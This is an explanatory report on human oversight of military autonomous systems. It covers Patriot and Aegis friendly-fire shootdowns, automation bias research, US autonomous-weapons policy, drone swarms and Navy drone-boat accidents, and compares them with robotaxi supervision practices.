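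### One pilot, several aircraft

In the 2000s the Air Force built a Predator station from which one pilot could control up to four aircraft. Each aircraft still had its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed five people at the controls instead of eight. The arrangement suited aircraft that were in transit or monitoring a quiet area. When one found a target or developed a fault, it could take all the pilot's attention, and someone else had to fly the others.

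The fan-out formula implies that a commander who staffs for quiet periods must keep spare pilots ready for busy ones, which cancels much of the saving from assigning several aircraft to each pilot. Combat flights have generally kept one crew for each aircraft.

### Giving tasks instead of flying

Newer programs try to use fewer people by having operators assign tasks to aircraft instead of flying them. The programs differ considerably in how much the operator still decides.

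| System, as of 2026 | What a human decides | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-9 Reaper | Course, where to look, each weapon release | Throughout the flight | Live video, radio, analysts' reports |
| Collaborative combat aircraft (prototypes) | Tasks and, by stated policy, the use of weapons | Before and during the mission | Sensor tracks on a cockpit or ground display |
| Large US Navy uncrewed vessels | Route, mission, when to take over | Mostly before departure | Radar, cameras, reports on the vessel's condition |
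| Ukrainian attack boats | Steering and attack | Throughout, while the link lasts | Video, usually by satellite |
| Ukrainian attack drones with terminal guidance | Which object to hit | Until the final stretch | Video from the drone |

A collaborative combat aircraft is an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. A fighter pilot would give it a task, such as searching an area ahead, and its software would work out how to fly there. The US Air Force's two competing prototypes, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril, first flew in August and October 2025. In an October 2025 demonstration, the pilot of a single-seat F-22 used a tablet to direct an MQ-20, an older uncrewed jet.

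The Air Force has planned on roughly two of these aircraft for each fighter. That is far fewer than Waymo's 43 cars per person, but the supervisor is also flying a fighter, perhaps under attack. The uncrewed aircraft will probably need decisions when the pilot has the least time to make them. The flights so far show that software can accept tasks and carry them out. Because they had no opponent, they provide little evidence about whether a pilot in combat can judge the tracks on a tablet well enough to approve a shot.

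Uncrewed boats give their supervisors more time to respond. In 2021 the US Navy vessel Nomad sailed 4,421 nautical miles from the Gulf of Mexico to California, 98% of it in autonomous mode. The percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because a ship needs the least help on the open ocean. Smaller, faster boats working close together have had more trouble. Reuters reported in August 2025 that during a test off California, one drone boat stalled and another hit it and went over its deck.

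The Pentagon now wants uncrewed systems in large numbers. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to propose its first permanent commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command working at a basic level by October 1 of that year. The memo also told the armed services to expect directions on career fields for robotics by December 4. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the Army's plans include autonomous resupply boats, reconnaissance and "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. The command may need new legislation for some of the powers Hegseth described.

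Career fields may be the most important item on that list. A cheap drone flown by video still needs a trained pilot, so a force that buys 10,000 of them also has to train enough pilots to fly them.

### Attack drones in Ukraine

Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A person usually flies each small attack drone, watching its video through goggles. The pilot's team may include a navigator, someone to prepare the explosive, and a driver.

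Jamming tends to be worst close to the target, and a low-flying drone can also lose its radio signal behind a hill or a row of trees. The usual software remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software tracks it and steers the drone toward it for the last few hundred meters, with or without a radio link. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

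At a 15% hit rate, a pilot needs an average of six or seven drones for each hit, and at 75% fewer than one and a half. Each drone still has its own pilot, but each pilot scores about five times as many hits with the same number of drones. This gain is larger than most attempts to let one person fly several aircraft have produced, though the estimate may overstate the software's benefit if it is based on the conditions developers prefer for demonstrations.

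Terminal guidance also means the operator must decide to strike earlier. A drone at 100 km/h takes about 18 seconds to cover 500 meters, and if the link has failed, nobody can call it off when a civilian appears or a soldier surrenders. A Reaper crew can still divert its missile over a similar period. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fiber, so jammers cannot cut the link and the pilot can keep making decisions until impact. The fiber limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

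The July 2026 Just Security analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which small drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could continue without a signal, pick out aircraft by computer vision and detonate on impact.

Russia's V2U drone may go further. Ukrainian intelligence says it can find, select and attack a target with no operator involved. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it is easier to learn from captured hardware what a drone can do than what its operators let it do.

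According to Just Security, Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each engagement. A change of policy could remove that step without any change to the aircraft.

### One person and a hundred robots

The best field evidence on supervising a large group of robots comes from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The program aimed to let a small infantry unit use up to 250 air and ground robots in a city. Teams tested their systems in field exercises at military training sites. The last exercise was in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, on the border of Tennessee and Kentucky.

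In one team, led by the defense company Raytheon BBN, a single "swarm commander" wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional map of the site. The commander chose a tactic, such as surrounding a building or searching a street, and an area for it, rather than steering individual robots. The software then assigned robots and planned their routes. Raytheon said that one person controlled 130 real robots and 30 simulated ones in the final exercise.

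Adams, Hamell and Walker (2025), in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the team's commander during that exercise. Julie Adams is a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, which was part of the team. Wearable sensors recorded signals such as heart rate and breathing, and an algorithm used such data to estimate five parts of workload: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. The researchers compared the sum of these estimates with a threshold for overload. They also asked for the commander's own ratings.

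The estimated workload often crossed the threshold, usually for a few minutes at a time, but the commander completed the missions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a swarm of about 100 robots of different types on realistic missions.

The conclusion seems right for the missions tested. One person supervising 100 robots is surprising when many laboratory studies used four or eight machines, but it was probably possible because the commander directed groups rather than individual robots. If each instruction goes to 20 robots, 100 robots need about as much attention as five. The person is then limited by how many groups need a new decision at the same time, so "one person, 100 robots" is a poor guide to staffing for any other swarm.

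The study had few participants, all from a team that had built and practiced with the system for years. An ordinary soldier with a few weeks' training might do much worse. The commander had help from people who set out the robots, changed batteries and watched for safety. Mission completion is also a fairly forgiving measure, because a swarm can lose a tenth of its robots, or miss something in one street, and still succeed.

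The exercise used markers and beacons to represent hostile people and hazards, so no enemy was trying to defeat the swarm. This setup can test whether the robots find things and react to them, but not what happens when an opponent jams the network, puts out decoys or learns within an hour how the swarm searches a building. Robots in an exercise tend to fail one at a time, but an enemy would try to make many fail at once, when the commander is already overloaded. The workload figures also leave out any strain and delay caused by knowing that a wrong decision could kill someone.

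### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, sets the American rule for how much a weapon may do by itself. Its categories depend more on who chooses the target than on how sophisticated the machine is. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. If operators can watch such a weapon and halt its attacks, it is "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

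A drone that finishes its attack on a tank the pilot has marked is semi-autonomous under these definitions. The phrase "specific groups" is harder to apply. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a human has selected those targets.

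The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls the word flexible, because the right level differs between weapons and situations. The primer also states that American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to a common belief. Human judgment does not require a human in the loop either. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously, as a separate Congressional Research Service note (2026) explains.

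For such a weapon, nearly all the human judgment comes before launch, as with the port truck that nobody watches. The directive requires the weapon to complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else to stop or request more input from the operator. How well these limits work depends on how well the commander knows who will be in that area when the weapon arrives.

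Autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before units receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. Several kinds of system are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack
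- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The defensive exemptions cover only "materiel" targets, meaning objects. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets under supervision can skip the senior review, but a sentry gun that selects human intruders as targets cannot. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, a summary in a database of AI laws, says the Pentagon must now tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days and give the reasons for it and its expected duration.

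Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the reviews to be transparent and the waivers limited. It also points out that the directive doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones.

### Has the rule changed?

The directive dates from 2012, and the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. President Trump issued it on June 5, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline was September 3. The update was still pending in late July, and it seems that no new text had been published by early December. Anyone with duties under the directive should check for a newer version, because the memorandum calls for both faster AI adoption and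 respect for the chain of command, and either aim could shape the revision.

The military has already revised its targeting doctrine, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026. The April revision predicts a shift from systems in which a human starts an action to ones in which AI starts it and a human monitors. It also says that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast in a chapter on the future and does not replace the approvals that the directive requires.

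A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official described a stricter practice than the directive requires. The statement also seems to conflict with the use of air defense systems that can select and engage missiles automatically, unless the official did not count their older software as AI.

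O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that in June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill that would keep lethal force under human authority. A law would be harder to waive than a directive, but its effect would depend largely on whether "authority" meant approving each attack or only the launch.

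Whether the Pentagon follows its existing rules matters as much as what the next version says. The directive requires monitoring to catch changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests. In October the GAO published a survey of officials from 10 military AI projects, which included tools for surveillance, decisions and target identification. Three of the officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain this. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the Pentagon's responsible-AI policy had filled three of its 10 posts by February.

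### Three military uses

The directive's exclusions and exemptions suggest a division that is more useful for comparison with road fleets than the type of vehicle.

Unarmed transport and surveillance are the military uses most like robotaxis and driverless trucks. A resupply boat can often wait for an operator's answer, and if it fails, usually only the boat and its cargo are lost. The directive excludes unarmed platforms. But surveillance can contribute to a death, because someone may order a strike based on information from a drone that misidentified a house.

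Crews have the least time to decide when they are defending against incoming weapons. A missile flying at 1 kilometer per second covers 30 kilometers in half a minute, so the crew has to make most of its decisions beforehand, by choosing what the system may fire at and where. Waiting can kill the people the system protects. The target usually has nobody aboard, although the Patriot and Aegis systems have both shot down crewed aircraft by mistake. In a September 2026 memo on defenses against drones, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also sped up approvals and asked for legal reviews within 10 days, but did not change the rules for operating these defenses.

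Forces attacking chosen targets can wait more often than forces defending against missiles. Delay may let the target escape or fire first, but in many cases the attacker loses only an opportunity, while a mistake can kill people who posed no threat. A human check therefore tends to carry less risk than in missile defense, and it protects more people.

Where an autonomous weapon is used matters as well as its purpose. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues that such weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat, where fighters hide among civilians. He was leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 when radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all appeared to identify the same enemy position. He authorized the snipers and machine-gun team to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. The case shows that agreement between sources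 can mislead an experienced human, so it does not by itself favor human judgment over software. Ramos accepts that software able to flag contradictions might have helped. The case does support his distinction between places, because far fewer harmless objects could be mistaken for a target on a ship's radar in an empty sea.

The same machine can switch uses within minutes. A Reaper may watch a road for ten hours and then fire a missile, and supervision that was adequate for surveillance may be far too limited for a strike.

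## When crews supervised weapons that act on their own

Patriot, the US Army's main air defense missile system, has been able to fire by itself since the Army fielded it in 1984. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side within eleven days and killed three airmen. Investigators from two countries examined the shootdowns, so there is unusually good evidence of how people supervise a weapon that makes most of the decisions.

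### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where a small crew watches the radar tracks. Software classifies each track by its speed, height, flight path and response to identification friend or foe (IFF). In IFF, the battery sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. If there is no reply, the track may be an enemy aircraft, a missile, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed.

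In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats, but an operator has to authorize each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. If the crew does nothing, a semi-automatic battery may let a real missile through, while an automatic one may fire by mistake. In either mode, the crew can still abort an interceptor in flight.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, but Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, so units were at first told not to use the automatic mode. They began using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex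 for a person to manage step by step. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident in the system, then cut crew training and assigned less experienced people to the crews.

He also criticizes the automatic mode because, once it is on, operators have few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado with a crew of two as it descended toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened.

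The battery was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed such a missile coming directly at them. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The British board of inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

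The battery challenged the track and got no reply. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Loading it might have helped, unless a power failure had stopped the aircraft from sending either code.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider airspace. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defense. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They fired, and both airmen died instantly.

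If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting seemed very dangerous to a crew that believed a missile was flying at them. A minute is much longer than a remote assistant usually spends on a robotaxi's question, but it was not enough here because nothing on the screen showed that the classification was wrong. A working link to someone who knew where the friendly aircraft were would have helped more than extra time.

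The British board called the crew fully trained, while a US Central Command report quoted by FlightGlobal called them newly trained, and both could be true. More usefully, the board criticized the crew's training for concentrating on generic threats and not on recognizing false alarms.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status, but the software could then fire on its own, so an order to ready a launcher could have the effect of an order to fire.

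On April 2, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who oversaw several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. The director wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Register (2004) reports that the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died instantly.

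Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the shot. That fits the Tornado, which the Patriot crew decided to fire on, but not Hawley's account of the F/A-18. The difference matters for prevention because requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado, where a human had already approved the shot.

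The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, unless its own controllers approved each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that approval, so the order practically took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. A commander who takes away an automatic function needs another way to do the same job in time.

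### More than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas. Eight of the engagements succeeded and one probably did. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for each missile.

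When friendly aircraft far outnumber missiles, even very accurate software can be wrong about many of the tracks it labels as missiles. If the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of the tracks it labeled as missiles would have been friendly aircraft. A crew taught that the software is 99.99% accurate would not expect this.

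The panel found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defense systems shared too little information. It also thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It recommended setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. In a third incident, an American pilot made the same kind of mistake without automation, attacking a Patriot battery that the pilot took for an enemy one.

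Hawley agrees that operators need more control but doubts that many crews could use it well. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are poor at this kind of watching, and that a supervised weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He is not a neutral judge of the Army, since he had made much the same argument in an unpublished 1992 paper, but that warning came eleven years before the shootdowns.

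By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. But it had not made training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Hawley writes that similar incidents still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Measuring automation bias

Kahn and colleagues define automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, and an error of commission when a person follows a wrong instruction from the system, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

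In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, 80 students did a simulated flight task. All of them had gauges that were always right, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, the students who had it followed the instruction about 65% of the time.

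Professionals can also follow automated advice that is wrong. In 1998, Mosier and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. Those who saw a false engine-fire message shut down the engine although other instruments contradicted it. In a 2023 study of 27 radiologists by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, a supposed AI system sometimes suggested the wrong category for a mammogram. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when its suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

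Experience protected the radiologists somewhat, but it may not protect everyone. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* notes that in the study of pilots, those with more experience were more likely to make errors of omission. Pilots may stop checking their equipment after years of flying with reliable systems, and training on equipment failures could teach them when to check.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested the problem by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, in some cases with advice from a human or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew more. A short introduction to an AI system might therefore make a crew overconfident. The study cannot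 establish that, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much people knew about AI. The participants were also members of the public whose lives did not depend on their answers.

The experiments show that people accept wrong advice they could have checked. They do not measure how often a Patriot crew with one minute to decide would do the same, and the crew that shot down the Tornado could check very little.

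### Aegis and the Vincennes

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships much as Patriot defends ground forces, and it has a similar automatic mode. But Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy taught their crews to treat the two systems differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy has several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and its training materials warn that parts of Aegis can fail.

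Human judgment did not prevent a much deadlier error on July 3, 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. They were fighting Iranian boats and had received intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark a year earlier. Like the Americans who followed the white car in Kabul, they seem to have interpreted what they saw as the threat they expected.

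Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis worked correctly, which is true of its data. But the ship's large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to work that out by comparing successive altitude readings during a gun battle, and the correct data did little good because people under stress could easily misread it in that form.

Another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024, and both aviators survived. In *Five minutes of chaos*, Seck (2025) reports that a Navy investigation blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. That finding weakens the contrast between a careful Navy and a trusting Army, since preferring human judgment helps little if the humans are poorly prepared.

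Doctrine and training explain part of the difference. The British findings link the decision to fire on the Tornado directly to what the Army had taught the Patriot crew. But the systems also differ in design. Aegis crews can separately switch on automatic IFF queries in a chosen area, automatic identification, and the removal of false tracks, which gives them more of the intermediate control that Hawley found missing in Patriot. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in how the military buys and develops software.

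The Navy's doctrine also moves closer to the Army's when time is short. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warns that a missing IFF reply may be an equipment fault, but tells sailors to assume the aircraft is hostile if they have little time. The same assumption led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. A few shootdowns under very different conditions cannot show which service's approach is safer. Comparing the two approaches would require counting the friendly aircraft each system tracked and those its crews nearly fired at.

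Friendly aircraft are still hard to identify during a mixed attack. Ryan reports in *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered* that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American fighters in March 2026 while Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking. All six crew members ejected safely. Central Command's initial statement did not identify the weapon that shot them down, so the incident should not be added to Patriot's record.

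### The Navy's drone boats

In 2025 the US Navy had several accidents while testing uncrewed boats. The tests involved no shooting, which makes it easier to see how software and operators can fail together.

In May, about 30 boats that relied on Anduril's Lattice software rejected their inputs and idled, according to *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a Law in Action blog relaying a Wall Street Journal story. Personnel were towing them to shore until 9 a.m. the next day. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but sailors complained in a follow-up report that company representatives had misguided the military. Idling is a reasonable response to a fault in one boat, but with so many idle at once, the boats were a hazard to other vessels, much as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan were to other traffic.

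On June 23, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of a California harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command", but did not say whether it came from a person or a technical malfunction (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

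In the July collision, one boat ran over a stalled boat while officials were still trying to fix a software glitch, Reuters reported. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. Stalls are ordinary in tests. The more serious failure was that nothing stopped the moving boat in time, although people already knew there was a problem.

An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomous software from outside suppliers. If so, an operator might not know whether the boat, the supplier's software or both had accepted a command. The Pentagon indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers.

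The Navy does not appear to have published a cause for the July collision. Meanwhile, both types of boat have been armed. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that BlackSea's boat took part in sinking a retired warship on July 17, 2026, after American forces used three of Saronic's Corsair boats to strike an Iranian naval base. These uses show that the boats can carry out an attack, but not that the Navy has fixed the faults from 2025.

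### Who gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over it. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it.

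| Case | Nearest human | Where official blame went |
|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Ship's crew | Inquiry found crew errors; Pentagon rejected a proposed letter of censure |
| Tornado, 2003 | Patriot crew | Eight factors, including software criteria, rules, training and equipment |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Tactical director | Army board recommended a reprimand |
| Towed drone boat, 2025 | Operator, if any | "Inadvertent command" from an unstated source |

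The F/A-18 case fits her argument best. The Army board thought the director had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and that the board was judging with hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He seems largely right. The director gave the order, but commanders had set things up so that preparing to fire and firing were the same act.

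*Machine Failing* describes a similar case, the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Outsiders can also assign blame before there is enough evidence. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributed the June command to a human, although the Navy had not. Similarly, a headline blamed human error for the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin before investigators had found a cause.

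The Tornado inquiry does not fit the tendency Elish describes, in which the nearest human gets the blame. The British board found that the crew had complied with their rules, and it looked for causes in the software, the missing equipment and the planning of flight routes. The Vincennes is a mixed case, because the crew took the blame but were not punished, and they had in fact misread correct data. The tendency is real, but it does not mean that the nearest human is never at fault. A fair inquiry has to establish what that person could see, what they could still change, and how long they had.

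Clearing the operator can also leave nobody responsible. The British summary does not identify who chose the overly broad missile criteria or who let the battery operate without its communications equipment. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military fields a system, and recommends certification before the military awards a contract. Certification might have caught the broad criteria, but it would not have fixed the missing radios or the unloaded IFF codes, which were the responsibility of commanders in Kuwait.

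## Civilian practices that military fleets can adopt

Some of the failures behind the Patriot shootdowns and the drone boat accidents also happen on the road, and robotaxi companies have practices that reduce them. Most of these practices require that the vehicle can stop safely and that the organization running it finds out about its own errors. Military supply trucks often meet both conditions, but missile batteries seldom do.

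Missy Cummings makes the comparison herself. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she draws five lessons from her time as a senior safety adviser at NHTSA:

- Human error moves from the driver to the people who write the software.
- The ways in which AI fails are hard to predict.
- Software that estimates probabilities does not have judgment, and cannot tell when its estimates are too poor to act on.
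- Keeping a model up to date matters as much as building it.
- A safe action by one machine, such as stopping, can cause trouble for the whole system.

Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, a set of slides for a workshop on uncrewed aircraft, applies the same lessons to "any kind of algorithmic decision maker". The Patriot case supports the first lesson, since somebody chose the overly broad missile criteria long before the crew saw the Tornado. The last lesson has held up best. She cited a traffic jam of 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection, and much larger failures followed in San Francisco and Wuhan. She also wrote that self-driving cars had about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions, but the later insurance institute data on Waymo suggest a lower rate than for human drivers.

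Cummings also says that the Defense Department lacks people with the technical competence to oversee AI, which would limit how well it could use any of these practices. She does not discuss the practices individually, so the judgments below about military use are inferences from the road cases and military rules, except where a source is cited.

### Certifying staff by task

Waymo certifies its assistants for each type of request and withdraws the certification after a mistake. According to the companies' letters to Markey, Tesla takes an operator off live work for coaching when an audit finds a gap in their knowledge, and May Mobility dismisses staff whose errors are severe or persistent. This works because the job divides into separate tasks, a colleague can take over, and the records show who made the mistake.

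These practices all apply to unarmed transport and surveillance. A supply unit could let a new supervisor confirm that a gate is open before letting them approve a route around an obstacle. An air defense battery could also divide its tasks this way, but it may have nobody to spare during an attack, and real engagements are so rare that it would have to find most errors in simulations. Suspending the crew that shot down the Tornado would have achieved little, because their replacements would have seen the same false missile on the screen.

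Operators who carry out attacks should be certified for the surroundings they work in as well as for the weapon. Someone who can identify a tank in open country may not be able to pick out the right car in a town. Suspending an operator after a wrongful strike is sensible, but it cannot replace a legal inquiry.

The Department of Defense's rules for accident inquiries, *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), forbid using privileged safety information, such as a statement given in confidence to a safety investigator, to support disciplinary or adverse administrative action. Withdrawing a certification might count as such an action, so a unit would be safer basing that decision on its ordinary logs or on a new test.

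### Staffing for the peak

A robotaxi company can forecast its ordinary peaks in workload, and it can take cars out of service during an unusual one, as Zoox does when its staff are overloaded. A supply unit can usually do both. An attacking force has some control over its peak because its commander decides when to launch, but a missile defense battery has almost none because the enemy decides how many missiles arrive at once.

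Suppose a base runs 60 driverless supply vehicles in six convoys of ten, with four supervisors on duty. Normally, each vehicle sends a help request every 30 minutes, and a supervisor takes one minute to handle it. Then a communications fault degrades the video and the vehicles' map updates. Each vehicle now sends a request every 10 minutes, and each takes two minutes to handle because the supervisor can barely see the road. These rates are invented, and a real unit should use its own.

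| | Normal day | After the fault, all six convoys running | After the fault, one convoy running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles in service | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Requests per hour | 120 | 360 at first | 60 |
| Work arriving per hour | 2 hours | 12 hours at first | 2 hours |
| Supervisors' utilization | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Average wait | 5 seconds | About 18 minutes | 10 seconds or less |

With all six convoys running, the queue stops growing only because waiting vehicles send no new requests. At that point, about 20 vehicles are moving, four are receiving help and 36 are waiting. Fewer vehicles could actually be moving, because in single file a stopped vehicle blocks the ones behind it.

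Keeping all six convoys moving during the fault, with supervisors busy no more than 70% of the time, would take 18 people instead of four. Few bases would pay for that many. Four supervisors could handle two convoys only if all of them were busy the whole time, so the sensible choice is to keep the most urgent convoy moving and halt the other five.

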